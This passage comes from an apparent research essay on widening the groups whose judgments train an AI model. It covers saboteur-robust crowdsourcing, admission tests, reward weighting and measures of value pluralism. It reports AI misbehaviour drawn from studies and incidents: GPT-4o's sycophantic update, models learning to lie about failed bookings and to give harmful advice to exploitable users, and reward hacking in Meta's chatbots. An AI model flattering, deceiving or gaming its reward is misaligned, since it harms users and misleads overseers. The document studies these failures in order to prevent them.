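| 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 | 20,000,000 |

The method looks for workers with similar taste. Two workers may have few rated items in common, so it first estimates which items each worker would rank highest, assuming that their preferences follow a limited number of patterns. The reliable workers should then form one large group with nearly the same favourites. Saboteurs could form a similar group by copying the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but shuffling the items. Once half of the workers are unreliable, the manager can tell which group to trust only by using their own ratings.

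Neither formula includes the number of workers, so fifty vetted teachers could check a crowd of any size by sharing the 200 checks at four each, or about 15 each with the logarithm included. This is the theorem's most encouraging result for staged widening, because supervision by the first group doesn't have to grow with each stage.

The workers' figure is far less practical. At one rating a minute, 160,000 ratings would take each worker more than a year of full-time work. The guarantee is also no use to a project with fewer than 160,000 workers, because the formula would then require each worker to rate more items than exist. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's figure is close to the minimum, but they suspect that workers could do fewer ratings. A developer could therefore try the method with a smaller crowd, though the guarantee would not apply.

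Reliable workers can differ from the manager, and some can be harsher than others, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. But weak agreement makes the guarantee much weaker. If items are simply good or bad and a reliable worker agrees with the manager 60 percent of the time, the guaranteed loss becomes six times ε. Bringing it back to ε would take 1,296 times as many ratings per worker. A bias shared by the reliable workers also breaks the guarantee, and it undermines Dawid and Skene's method as well.

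### Asking less of each teacher

Later work reduces the number of ratings each person has to give, usually by assuming a much larger crowd. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider n yes-or-no questions, with each person answering a random r of them. If reliable people make mistakes with probability p, then nearly all the correct answers are recoverable when

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)ʳ

If each person answers ten questions and the reliable people make no mistakes, slightly more than one reliable person in 1,024 is enough. If the reliable people have a 10 percent error rate, about one in 357 is needed. Below the threshold, the unreliable people can arrange their answers so that the dataset contains no information. The number of trusted answers needed doesn't depend on the number of questions, n, but the number of people needed grows as nʳ, where r is the number of questions each person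 answers. For 1,000 questions and ten answers each, that is 10³⁰ people. If each person answers only two questions, a million people might be enough, but more than a quarter of them would have to be reliable even if they made no mistakes.

*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to ordinary rating, in which each source supplies a small batch of data. A rating is a weighted sum of an item's features plus noise, and the aim is to recover the weights that the reliable sources share. For chatbot answers, the features might be honesty, warmth and brevity, and the weights would be how much people care about each.

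If 1 percent of sources are reliable, the previous best method needed at least about 100 ratings from each source and could return a list of around 10,000 candidates. One version of the new method needs around ten ratings from each and returns about 100 candidates, though these figures leave out constants that may be large. Using fewer ratings per source requires more computation and many more sources. The method also assumes the features follow a well-behaved statistical distribution.

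Another advance makes the best candidate more accurate. Suppose a teacher's answers to d questions are a point in d-dimensional space, and the developer wants the average position of the honest teachers. Efficient earlier methods had an error of at least about √log(1/α) standard deviations, which is more than one when a quarter of teachers are honest. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that the error can be as small as the developer likes if the list is allowed to grow to about

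e^(log²(1/α) / ε²)

where ε is now the error in standard deviations and the exponent again omits a constant. They also prove that no method can do much better. With a quarter of teachers honest and an error of 0.5, the list has around 2,200 candidates, and roughly 31 trusted points are enough to choose from it. Estimating the average from trusted data alone would take about 40,000 points if there were 10,000 questions, so the untrusted data can save a great deal of vetting.

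But if the developer wants an error of 0.1, the list grows to about 10⁸³ candidates. Even in the easier case, the amount of untrusted data grows exponentially with the length of the list. Chen and colleagues also assume that honest answers follow a bell curve, with the same spread on every question and no correlation between questions. People's opinions rarely fit these assumptions, since someone's view on abortion often helps predict their view on euthanasia.

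### Who chooses the correct answers

All these results depend on the trusted sample coming from the distribution the developer wants to learn. That assumption is reasonable when the questions have correct answers, because any accurate group will give the same ones. It is harder to justify when people disagree about values, because they are disagreeing about whose judgments should count.

Meister and Valiant's title refers to this property. They imagine a company with a large set of product ratings and no record of who gave them. If the company hires a few students to rate some of the products, it can use their ratings to recover what students think of the whole range. Hiring pensioners instead would let it recover pensioners' preferences from the same data. Similarly, a developer who checks newcomers against the first group would recover the first group's values.

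Suppose that of 5,000 newcomers, 2,000 share the first group's views, 2,000 are just as careful but hold the opposite views, and 1,000 are saboteurs working together. An ideal method would return three candidates, and a trusted sample from the first group would choose the one that matches its own views. It would make the same choice if the 2,000 dissenters were also saboteurs. This might protect the model very well, but widening would add thousands of judgments without adding a new point of view. That is acceptable if the newcomers are there for what Coyne calls extending the designers' judgment, but not if they are there to correct the first group.

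Some methods give dissenters a negative trust weight. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes one that, according to its impact statement, needs a reliable majority and could override valid minority preferences. With a trusted sample from the first group, the method would no longer need a reliable majority, but it could still override those preferences.

Dividing people into reliable and unreliable can also fail because honest teachers have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who mildly prefers answer A, and would choose it 70 percent of the time, can give it a much higher score by choosing it every time. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that existing training methods reward this behaviour. It also proves that any method which never rewards misreporting may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best attainable benefit to k raters, or 2 percent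 with 50 raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that the incentive disappears in the limiting case where each person always chooses the same way, because they then have no strength of preference to exaggerate.

A developer can use the list better if people outside the first group also help choose from it. Each candidate represents a possible camp, and the source records can help the developer tell whether that camp reflects a real disagreement or a coordinated attack. People outside the first group could examine what the camp wants before the developer discards its judgments. Skilled saboteurs could still pass, but they would have to work much harder than those in the voting example.

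The developer could also draw the trusted sample at random from the public and vet its members only for identity and care. The target would then be the spread of honest opinion instead of the first group's position. This sample would have to be larger. Suppose honest people are evenly split on a question and saboteurs shift the pooled result to 60–40. A random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect the shift from that question alone. Reducing the margin to five points would take almost 400 people.

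## Deciding when to admit the next group and how much weight to give it

Once a developer has some way of telling which newcomers to believe, two decisions remain for each new group: when it should start teaching the model, and how much its judgments should count. The developer can settle both in advance with a procedure like this:

1. Train the model on the current group's judgments and save a copy.
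2. Run the admission test on that copy. If it fails, collect more teaching from the current group before adding anyone.
3. Add the new group at a low weight, so that it supplies perhaps 10 percent of the training signal.
4. Compare the new model with the saved one, using the admission test and conversations from the new group.
5. Raise the new group's weight if the comparison goes well, hold it if the results are unclear, and return to the saved copy if the model breaks a limit.

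The developer repeats the last three steps until the group reaches its planned weight. The developer should write down the thresholds before seeing any results, since a team that has spent months on a stage will want it to pass.

Meta followed a similar loop for its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions. Meta developed the first seven mainly with internal testers and hired annotators. After the public launch in July 2024, it also used the public's conversations with the chatbots. Each new version went to about 10 percent of users for a week, while another 10 percent kept the current one. Seven of the eight versions after launch increased engagement. The best of them raised a measure of how regularly people used the chatbots by 8.8 percent and a measure of how much they used them by 19.4 percent.

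This is the closest real case to staged widening, but the public mostly supplied the conversations, and trained annotators still made most of the judgments. The project also aimed to keep people chatting, which is a poor measure of values. It shows that a company can run such a loop at scale, but not whether staging produces a better model, because Meta didn't train a pooled version for comparison.

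### What the admission test has to detect

An admission test needs data the model hasn't trained on and a pass mark set beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method with both. It splits the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate model and the other to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such methods are appealing because people can state a limit directly, such as a 5 percent chance of harm, without tuning penalty weights by trial and error.

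A strict limit on the failure rate requires many test prompts. A random set of prompts can miss a rare failure just as a random group of teachers can miss a minority view, and the arithmetic is the same. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent, a developer needs 59 prompts with no failures, and for a limit of 0.1 percent it needs 2,995. Retries weaken the guarantee because a model exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer submits ten such models, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes, so each retry should face a stricter test.

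An average can hide harm to a few people. A model that always misleads 2 percent of users and never the rest has a failure rate of 2 percent, which would meet a 5 percent limit. The developer should set limits for each kind of user as well as for the whole population.

The quality of the test labels matters too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers, then measured reward models' accuracy before and after training. When one randomly chosen annotator's opinion counted as the correct answer, accuracy went from 59.01 to 59.02 percent. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.84 to 70.86 percent. A test with one opinion per item could also hide a decline. But a test restricted to unanimous items would leave out the contested questions, so those need a separate test that compares the model's answers with the spread of people's opinions.

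Meta's twelfth version suggests another useful check. The team measured how often its reward models preferred each new version's answers to the previous version's, and successful versions usually won 50 to 65 percent of the time. A reward model trained on public conversations preferred version 12 70.7 percent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations preferred it 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, measured use of the chatbots fell by 2.9 percent. The language model had learned to exploit errors in the public-conversation reward model. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

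With staged widening, the developer could train a reward model on each group's judgments and make the same comparison. A large gap would be a reason to keep the new group's weight unchanged and read the answers on which the two models disagree. It wouldn't prove the newcomers wrong, because honest disagreement would also produce a gap. Meta could settle the question with a live test of engagement, but there is no equally simple measure of honesty or kindness.

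### Ways to keep what the first group taught

Later training can erase earlier lessons, so each stage needs some way to preserve them. The most direct is replay, which mixes some of the earlier data into the new training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several methods in a two-stage case: a company trains a model to be safe, then a customer fine-tunes it on data that may include harmful examples. The best results came from a form of replay that stores the safe model's outputs as well as the prompts. It minimizes

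error on new data + λ × (current outputs − stored outputs)²

where the outputs are the model's raw scores for each possible next token, and λ sets how strongly training preserves them. This worked better than penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, and better than merging the weights of models trained on the two tasks.

Retraining on example answers can change how often a model refuses requests far more than matching its old outputs does. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three tasks in turn (writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions) and mixed 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000. Training a Mistral model on the example answers left its rate of compliance with harmful requests 51.1 percentage points below the starting level and raised its refusal rate on a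 difficult set of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Matching the original model's outputs on the same examples lowered harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised unnecessary refusals by 5.1. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar when the researchers combined the two methods, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss the extra refusals.

Output matching therefore suits a developer who wants to keep the first-stage model as it is. Training on the example answers can move the model well beyond where the first group left it, especially when the examples come from elsewhere, as they did here. The amount of replay can vary. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) increase it for whichever material the model is forgetting, and report results at least as good as those from carefully tuned fixed amounts.

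Replay can work without the original data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models generate their own replay text before learning something new. When they taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a hardware design language, a penalty for changing its predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting. But a small model that had already trained on a huge amount of text could learn new material only by losing some of the old. Self-generated text would help a developer who had deleted a teacher's records, but it would also preserve whatever that teacher had taught.

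The effect of a penalty on distance from the earlier model depends on what material the developer uses to measure that distance. Developers usually use the prompts in the current stage. If newcomers ask mainly about cooking, the penalty mostly misses changes in what the model says about euthanasia. This may explain why *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* found that such a penalty gave minimal protection, while Marek and colleagues, who measured distance on earlier material, found a large benefit. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in other ways.

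Developers can also keep a separate reward model for each group and combine the scores, which makes it easy to change a group's weight or leave the group out to see what it contributes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's AI assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness model and 0.3 to a safety model, both based on expert annotators' judgments. They then added a third model, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji, and tried three weights for it.

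| Weight on user reactions | Share of total weight | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The first increase in weight raised reactions by about 2.4 percent for each percent of helpfulness lost, and the second raised them by about 1.5 percent. These ratios are rough, because the 9.7 percent gain has a margin of error of about nine points either way. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Safety scores also fell. Users rarely leave a heart when the model refuses a request, even if it is right to refuse.

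Combining the groups' scores raises two further problems. First, the scores may have different scales, since a reward model trained on people who nearly always agree produces larger differences between answers. A group with a nominal weight of 0.3 can then have more effect than one with a weight of 0.7. Second, in a weighted sum, a high enough score from users can make up for a bad score on safety. A fixed safety threshold prevents this by excluding any answer that scores below it, however much users like the answer. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for helpfulness, counting user reactions only when the helpfulness score is high.

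Fixed limits give the strongest protection against changes by later groups, including honest ones. They suit a short list of rules, such as refusing to help someone make a weapon, but are a bad way to protect the first group's views on politics or manners.

### A schedule with numbers

Suppose 50 vetted teachers give 20,000 comparisons, 1,000 screened raters then give 50,000, and users finally give 1,000,000. If every comparison counts equally, the vetted teachers' share falls from 28.6 percent after the second stage to 1.9 percent after the third. To hold a share s, each of their comparisons needs a weight of

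s / (1 − s) × (other people's comparisons / their own comparisons)

For a 30 percent share, this is 0.3 / 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.07, in the second stage and 0.3 / 0.7 × 52.5, or 22.5, in the third.

Users can join in stages. A random sample of 7,800 of their comparisons would make up 10 percent of the unweighted data, which is enough for a first trial.

Giving the vetted teachers 30 percent of the total weight doesn't let them overrule everyone else. If 80 percent of them prefer answer A and 80 percent of the others prefer B, a reward model that weights every comparison equally scores B about 1.3 points higher. With the vetted teachers at 30 percent, B still leads by about 0.5. They would need half of the total weight, or a weight of 52.5 per comparison, to produce a tie. Any rule that must hold despite such a disagreement should be a fixed limit.

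The cost of a large weight is overfitting to a few people. Each vetted teacher's 400 comparisons count as 9,000, so one person controls 0.6 percent of the training signal instead of 0.04 percent. If users average five comparisons each, a vetted teacher has as much influence as 1,800 users. A careless habit or an odd opinion gets the same multiplier. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

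(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The formula gives about 550 when applied to people, with each person weighted by their total influence. A project with more than 200,000 contributors would therefore average out personal quirks no better than one with 550 contributors of equal influence. The model may also memorize the wording of answers that count 22.5 times, instead of learning the reasons for preferring them.

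Using fewer of the users' comparisons reduces the memorization. If the developer uses 100,000 instead of a million, the vetted teachers need a weight of only 3.2. Those 100,000 comparisons should come from as many users as possible. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on datasets of equal size and got better results when the data came from ten times as many people. The vetted teachers could also make more comparisons. At one a minute, they could produce 450,000 in about 150 hours each and would then need no extra weight.

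Neither change reduces the concentration of influence, because 50 people would still hold 30 percent of it. A better solution is to let the screened raters share the protected portion once they pass the admission test. If the first two groups hold 30 percent together, each of their comparisons needs a weight of 6.1, and the effective number of contributors rises from about 550 to about 5,100.

### What users can teach

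Users know things that vetted teachers don't, such as what they meant by a question and whether the code ran. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that 26.5 percent of users' messages in the WildChat conversations refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer. Users also want different things. In a sample of 5,000, about 60 percent seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24 percent wanted answers a beginner could follow, a preference that fifty specialists might never discover.

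In one study, researchers had a Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In a second method, a reward model scored answers using a summary of what each user had liked before. Both methods improved personalization and instruction-following, and the second reached a win rate of 77.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, higher than any method they compared it with. Training on feedback from simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematics without correcting them raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. Filtering out low-quality feedback was essential.

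Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need no rewrite or reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how probable each token of its original answer would have been. Each token's training signal is

log(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

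The unwanted words become less likely in hindsight, so training discourages them. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and did slightly better on every other test. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent on hard math and coding prompts.

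These gains make a good case for admitting users eventually. They also fit the order staged widening recommends, since the chat models had already been through ordinary training on curated data. But nobody trained a version on everything at once for comparison. Both studies and the one by Peng and colleagues rely on WildChat, so they are less independent than they look. Their tests mostly measure how well a model follows instructions and answers questions, which is only a small part of its values.

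Peng and colleagues' work shows that a few corrections can largely determine how cautious a reward model is. They extracted 186,000 judgments from users' reactions and trained reward models that performed about as well as conventional ones. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers had another model find 572 such complaints, about 0.3 percent of the labels, and overrule them. These corrections raised how often their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. They also lowered how often it preferred a helpful answer when the request was harmless, from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

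### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal.

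The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily), and none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good results, and it launched the update.

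The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

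OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also contributed in some cases. Georgetown Law puts more emphasis on user satisfaction and on cuts to safety staff and testing. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure came from the ratings. But adding any signal reduces the others' share of the total. In Han and colleagues' experiment, safety kept its weight of 0.3 but fell from 30 to 23 percent of the total when user reactions had their highest weight.

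A sycophancy test that could block the release would probably have caught the problem. The developer could ask the model the same question several times, state a different user opinion each time, and count how often the model changes its answer to match. If the old model did this on 10 percent of questions and the new one on 15 percent, about 700 questions per model would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test should also include users who describe risky plans, such as stopping medication, and vetted teachers should judge the replies. Georgetown Law points out that public tests for sycophancy already existed.

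The A/B test was much less likely to catch the flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then checked whether users approved of it, so flattery could improve both results. When a new group's approval is part of the reward, the admission test needs to measure something else. The testers' doubts should also have been enough to hold the update while they collected examples. OpenAI had tested each change alone, which can't reveal a problem that appears only when changes are combined. To find the cause, it could have trained a copy with every change except the user ratings.

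Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other evaluations and announce even subtle updates. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteered to give direct feedback. This would add a stage between staff and the public, although volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic about the product. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI had made these changes.

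### When users reward harmful answers

Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how a model could learn something harder to detect. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users, who sometimes approved of harmful answers. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence if the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell simulated customers that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed, because they couldn't see the error.

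The harm can also be selective, and a small minority of users can be enough to cause it. When only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognize them from their background and gave them bad advice while answering everyone else appropriately. The researchers had designed these users' feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real people.

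Replay and filtering gave only limited protection here. Harmful behaviour remained common even when standard safety datasets made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Those datasets also made the model look safer on public tests, where even the most harmful models often scored about the same as before training. Using another model to remove conversations it judged harmful had mixed results. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but tried to talk customers out of booking instead.

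Vetted teachers should therefore judge the new group's own conversations, especially the ones that users rated highly, as well as a standard set of test questions. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of conversations, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such conversation. The teachers also need to see what the user couldn't, such as the failed booking.

Users can teach a model to fail even without manipulation. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In a shopping task, a separate model picked those attempts based on the users' reactions. One version of this separate model misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models trained on its choices collapsed after the first night. A later version first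 checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained on that version's choices stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, then slowly declined because they had too few examples to learn from.

In a customer-service task, users couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80 percent of the attempts it approved, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Users are good judges of whether an answer was clear or polite, but for results they can't see, a developer should check the outcome directly and give users' thanks no weight. Kongsilp's two-week results suggest that passing the comparison once isn't enough, so the developer should keep repeating it as long as users are teaching the model.

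## How values narrow and how to measure it

A model's values narrow when they come to reflect fewer of the views held among the people it affects. A developer can sincerely want to widen, admit every group on schedule, and still end up with a model that reflects the views of a few. The admission test can exclude everyone who disagrees, and preference optimization can turn a modest majority among the remaining teachers into near-unanimity.

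### When newcomers must agree to get in

Suppose newcomers have to match the first group's answers on at least 80 percent of the test questions, and 30 percent of those questions are contested. Newcomers who share the first group's views match 95 percent of its answers. Dissenters are just as careful, so they also match 95 percent on the uncontested questions, but only 5 percent on the contested ones. Their expected score is

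0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 = 68 percent

On a test of 100 questions, almost none of them would reach 80. If only 10 percent of the questions were contested, they would score 86 percent on average, and nearly all would pass. They become more likely to fail than pass when more than about one question in six is contested.

Screening the first teachers by agreement carries the same risk, but repeating the screening at later stages also makes the result look like a consensus. If 400 of 1,000 applicants are dissenters, the test admits the other 600. Any two of those 600 agree on about 90 percent of the contested questions, and the developer may mistake this for independent confirmation by 600 new people. If those 600 then help set the standard for the next group, the same kind of dissenter fails again. Trust weights can have a similar effect without excluding anyone, by reducing a careful minority's influence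 to zero.

Scattered disagreement lowers an applicant's score much less. Someone who rejects the first group's answer on half of the contested questions would score 81.5 percent and pass. The test mainly excludes people who disagree consistently, such as members of a religious tradition not represented in the first group. People who disagree consistently are also the most likely to add a missing point of view.

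A low score may come from a different reading of the instructions rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same questions again wouldn't reveal this, because each rater applies their own meaning consistently. If an unclear instruction caused the disagreement, the developer can rewrite the instruction instead of rejecting the applicant.

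### How optimization exaggerates a majority

Suppose admission goes well and the teachers split 60 to 40 between answers A and B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405 points, so the reward model has recorded the disagreement correctly. In preference optimization, the model's final odds of giving A instead of B are

reference odds × e^(0.405 / τ)

where τ is again the strength of the reference-model penalty. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and τ is 1, the odds are 1.5 and the split stays at 60/40. If τ is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the split becomes 98/2.

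Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that, in general, training raises the teachers' odds to the power 1/τ. They report that developers typically use values of τ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, training turns an 80/20 split into 99.9999 percent for the majority's answer. With no penalty, the minority's answer disappears, a result related to what *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference collapse.

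These figures describe a fully optimized model choosing between two fixed answers. Real training stops earlier, and a model that writes a paragraph can describe both views. Some exaggeration is also useful. If teachers split 60/40 on a factual question because some of them were careless, the developer wants the better answer every time. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and they think random error may explain much of the disagreement.

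In staged widening, τ also determines how much of the first group's teaching survives, so raising it to 1 is not a simple remedy. Suppose the first group left the model giving answer A 10 percent of the time, and later teachers prefer A by 60 to 40. The model ends up giving A 14 percent of the time with τ at 1 and 87 percent of the time with τ at 0.1. Neither result is close to the later teachers' 60 percent, because the strong penalty keeps the model near the first group's view and the weak one exaggerates the later majority's.

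Slocum and colleagues offer a method, Soft Preference Learning, that splits the penalty in two. One coefficient, α, rewards variety in the model's answers, and the other, β, rewards staying close to the reference model. The final odds become

(reference odds)^(β/α) × (teachers' odds)^(1/α)

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the model in the example would give A 55 percent of the time. But in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, quality fell when α was high, and the best results came from settings between standard training and proportional representation.

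### Measuring how much has been lost

How to measure narrowing depends on how the developer wants the model to handle disagreement. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts three aims with a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. Overton pluralism means presenting all reasonable views on a subject. Steerable pluralism means expressing a particular group's view when the context calls for it. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as the population does.

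For questions with fixed options, a common measure of fit is the total variation distance:

½ × sum over all options of |share of people − share of the model's answers|

It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Suppose the 60/40 split comes from two groups. A group with 80 percent of the people prefers A by 70 to 30, while only 20 percent of the other group prefers A. The table compares a model that keeps the 60/40 split with one that optimization has pushed to 98/2.

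| Measure | Model at 60/40 | Model at 98/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the whole population | 0 | 0.38 |
| Distance from the larger group | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Distance from the smaller group | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Gap between best- and worst-served groups | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of answers | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| Distance from an evenly split group never used in training | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Even a model that matches the population perfectly serves the smaller group badly, because one set of proportions can't match two different groups. Giving A 45 percent of the time would put both groups at a distance of 0.25, but the larger group would be worse off and the model would no longer match the population. The developer has to decide before looking at the results whether matching the population matters more than serving both groups equally.

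*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how an overall score can hide errors about groups. If one of two equal-sized groups prefers A by 80 to 20 and the other prefers B by 80 to 20, a model that gets the two groups exactly backwards has an overall distance of 0 but a distance of 0.6 from each group. A small distance can also hide a missing view. If people split 70, 20 and 10 percent among three answers and the model splits 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers.

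The effective number of answers measures how varied a model's answers are. It is e raised to the entropy of those answers, so two equally common answers count as 2 and a model that always gives the same answer scores 1. The number is informative only when compared with the same number for people, because a model that answers at random scores high and people sometimes do agree.

The last row of the table requires a group whose answers the developer never uses for training, admission tests or choosing between versions. If each new stage brings the model closer to the admitted groups but further from the reserved one, the model is adapting to its teachers in ways that make it fit other people worse. Wu and Bodhwani recommend holding out questions as well as groups. They also warn about small samples. With 50 respondents, even a perfect model would seem to be about 0.06 away from a group that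 splits evenly on a two-option question, so the group that looks worst served may just have the fewest respondents.

For free-form answers, Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of people's views that the model expresses, and validity as the share of the model's views that people actually hold. A model could raise its coverage by inventing dozens of positions, but its validity would fall. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses 60 questions, groups respondents by opinion, and scores how well a model's response represents each group. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between this kind of coverage and political neutrality, so a cautious, centrist answer does not necessarily represent a broad range of views.

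### How narrow current models are

The available studies look at models trained in ordinary ways, so they show how narrow a model can be without staging but don't measure how much staging would add.

The first comparisons used opinion surveys. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,506 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that they, and also Durmus and colleagues, found that models reflected the views of some demographic groups poorly, even when told to answer as those groups. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the share of people who chose each OpinionQA answer. On new questions, its average distance from the human responses was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the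 original model, using a measure that also counts how far apart the answers are. Improvement on one topic carried over to another only if the two were related. In a separate experiment with answers from a television quiz, similar training reduced some of the model's creative ability.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) moved from surveys to conversations. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

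One of PRISM's experiments resembles choosing the first group an AI learns from. It drew random groups of 10 to 100 people, used each group's ratings to pick its favourite model, and calculated how much everyone else would like that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over tended to choose worse for those they left out. In the US sample, 100 white participants chose better for the population on average than 100 representative ones did, but worse for people who weren't white. The most popular model in that sample was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others. These groups chose among finished models rather than training one, but the experiment shows that a choice can raise the average while leaving a minority worse off.

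Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the variety of people's preferences with the variety of models' answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary Llama answer, and the researchers prepared the other three, usually to vary on one of two scales. The scales run from traditional to secular values and from concern with security to self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the scales.

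People were spread widely around the middle in every country. In English, all 21 models were almost always on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41 percent of the human scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi. The difference in spread is probably somewhat exaggerated. Chance would scatter the people more, since each person's position came from about 14 choices and each model's from 42 prompts, but it wouldn't put all the models on the same side.

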